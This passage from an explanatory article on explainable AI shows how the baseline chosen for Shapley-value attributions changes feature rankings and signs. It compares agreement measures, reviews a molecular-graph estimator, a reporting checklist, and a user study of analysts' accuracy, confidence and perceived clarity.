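- Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear among the k largest scores under both baselines, divided by k. Here "largest" ignores the sign.
- Rank correlation compares the whole order. Spearman's version is 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
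- The share of sign changes is the proportion of features that score positive under one baseline and negative under the other.

Comparing each baseline with the street average, and ranking by size without the sign, gives:

| Baseline | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House next door | 0.5 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Median house | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Zero | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

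The zero baseline agrees perfectly with the street average on the first two measures, but half of the attributions differ in sign. Anyone who checked only the ranking would conclude that the default was harmless and tell the owner that good insulation was lowering the prediction.

Two random choices of two features out of four share one feature on average, so a top-2 overlap of 0.5 is no better than chance here. In a table with hundreds of columns, the order of many tiny scores can dominate the rank correlation, and sign changes among those scores hardly matter. Top-k overlap is the most relevant measure if readers will see only the top few features.

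### Accuracy under a baseline is not agreement between baselines

The effect of the baseline depends on the model and on which baselines are compared. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared Shapley values under eight ways of representing absence. Marginal replacement and the product of marginals produced similar rankings, but a zero baseline did not match the methods that draw values from data.

A result from chemistry measures something other than sensitivity, though it looks like evidence that sensitivity is low. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) estimates Shapley values for models that take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes. It runs the model with different sets of atoms replaced by a baseline, then fits a compact approximation whose structure follows the graph. It computes the Shapley values from this approximation without running the original model again.

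They tested three baselines on 30 molecules each, with at most 20 atoms per molecule. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional:

| Baseline for a missing atom | Similarity to exact Shapley values | Similarity for pairwise interactions | Spread of the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the molecule's atoms | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.20 |
| All zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.24 |
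| All ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 6.45 |

Heidari and Rabusseau compared each estimate of the Shapley values with the exact values for the same baseline, so the first column of results shows that the estimator is accurate under all three baselines. It doesn't show whether an atom that matters under one baseline also matters under another, although they describe the Shapley values as robust to the choice of baseline.

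The heating example shows the difference. Its scores are exact, so each column has a similarity of 1 with the correct scores for its own baseline. The similarity between the street-average and next-door columns is only 0.67.

The last column of the molecule table suggests that the baseline matters. With a baseline of all ones, the model's outputs varied about 30 times as much across sets of missing atoms as with the average. Estimates of pairwise interactions were also worst with the all-ones baseline.

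### What to report

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Two items directly concern the baseline. One is to report the baseline itself, or the dataset that supplies it and the number of samples. The other is to report how the study represents absent features, for example with a fixed value, marginal replacement or conditional replacement.

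Several other items affect how a reader interprets the baseline. Applied to the heating example, they might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Heating formula; predicted kWh per month for one house |
| Features and display | Four columns; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Baseline | Street average: 105 m², 20 °C, 13 cm, 3 occupants |
| Meaning of absence | Fixed value, one feature replaced at a time |
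| Approximation | None; exact calculation |
| Known problems | Insulation changes sign against the house next door |

The remaining items cover the sampling or path, the mathematical properties of the method, a check that randomising the model or its training labels changes the scores, and measures of faithfulness and stability. If the faithfulness measure is a deletion test, its filler needs reporting too.

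Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores should depend on the stated baseline, and that this dependence is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unnamed or present the scores as the one true attribution. The heating example supports this view, because a method that gave insulation the same score against both neighbours would be wrong about at least one of them.

But reporting a baseline doesn't make it a good choice. A study could report a zero baseline for the thermostat and still base its scores on a prediction of negative energy. The checklist doesn't require a reason for the choice or results under a second baseline, and both would be worth adding.

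Short labels such as "zero baseline" can also mislead, because zero is often the average colour after normalisation. Sarpong and Commey advise that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or average image is better. To make clear which baseline was used, a report should give its value in the original units and the stage at which the replacement happened.

They also suggest a check for when two methods disagree:

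1. Confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their ways of representing absence.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

### What people do with the scores

A well-documented baseline may still be of little use to the person reading the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

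The eight formulations were a zero baseline, a mean baseline, uniform replacement, marginal replacement, the product of marginals, conditional replacement and two that depend on the model's output. One of these two, the search counterfactual, searches for a small change to the case that would produce a chosen prediction and takes replacement values from the changed case. The other, the filtered version, takes them only from background rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range, for example by comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones.

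Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, and short reasons, such as that a value was high. They decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

None of the formulations reliably improved accuracy, but conditional replacement, the search counterfactual and the mean baseline raised confidence substantially. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Accuracy depended mostly on the model, and the odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's error grew.

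Clarity did depend on the formulation. Compared with the average explanation, the odds that participants called an explanation clear were 1.52 times as high for the product of marginals and 0.57 times as high for the zero baseline. If participants called 60 percent of average explanations clear, they would call about 70 percent clear with the product of marginals and about 46 percent with the zero baseline. Uniform replacement and the filtered version also scored poorly on clarity.

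Standard tests didn't predict these ratings. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test but was rated worst for clarity. Participants found the filtered version confusing, even though it concentrated the scores on the fewest features, which many researchers assume makes an explanation easier to read.

The researchers compared the formulations using networks trained to predict Shapley values quickly, and some of these predictions were inaccurate. The predicted top feature matched that of a slower, more precise calculation only 63 percent of the time for conditional replacement and 53 percent for the search counterfactual, the lowest rates of the eight formulations. These two formulations also raised people's confidence the most. The confidence results therefore may not show how people would respond to accurate conditional or counterfactual scores, but they do suggest that people can become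 more confident even when the top feature in an explanation is often wrong.

For clear explanations, the researchers recommend marginal replacement, the product of marginals or conditional replacement, but they advise caution with conditional replacement because it affects confidence. They tested only Shapley values on tabular data, so the ratings may differ for occlusion scores. An organisation that plans to show occlusion scores to its analysts could run a small version of the study, including cases without an explanation, and measure accuracy as well as confidence.
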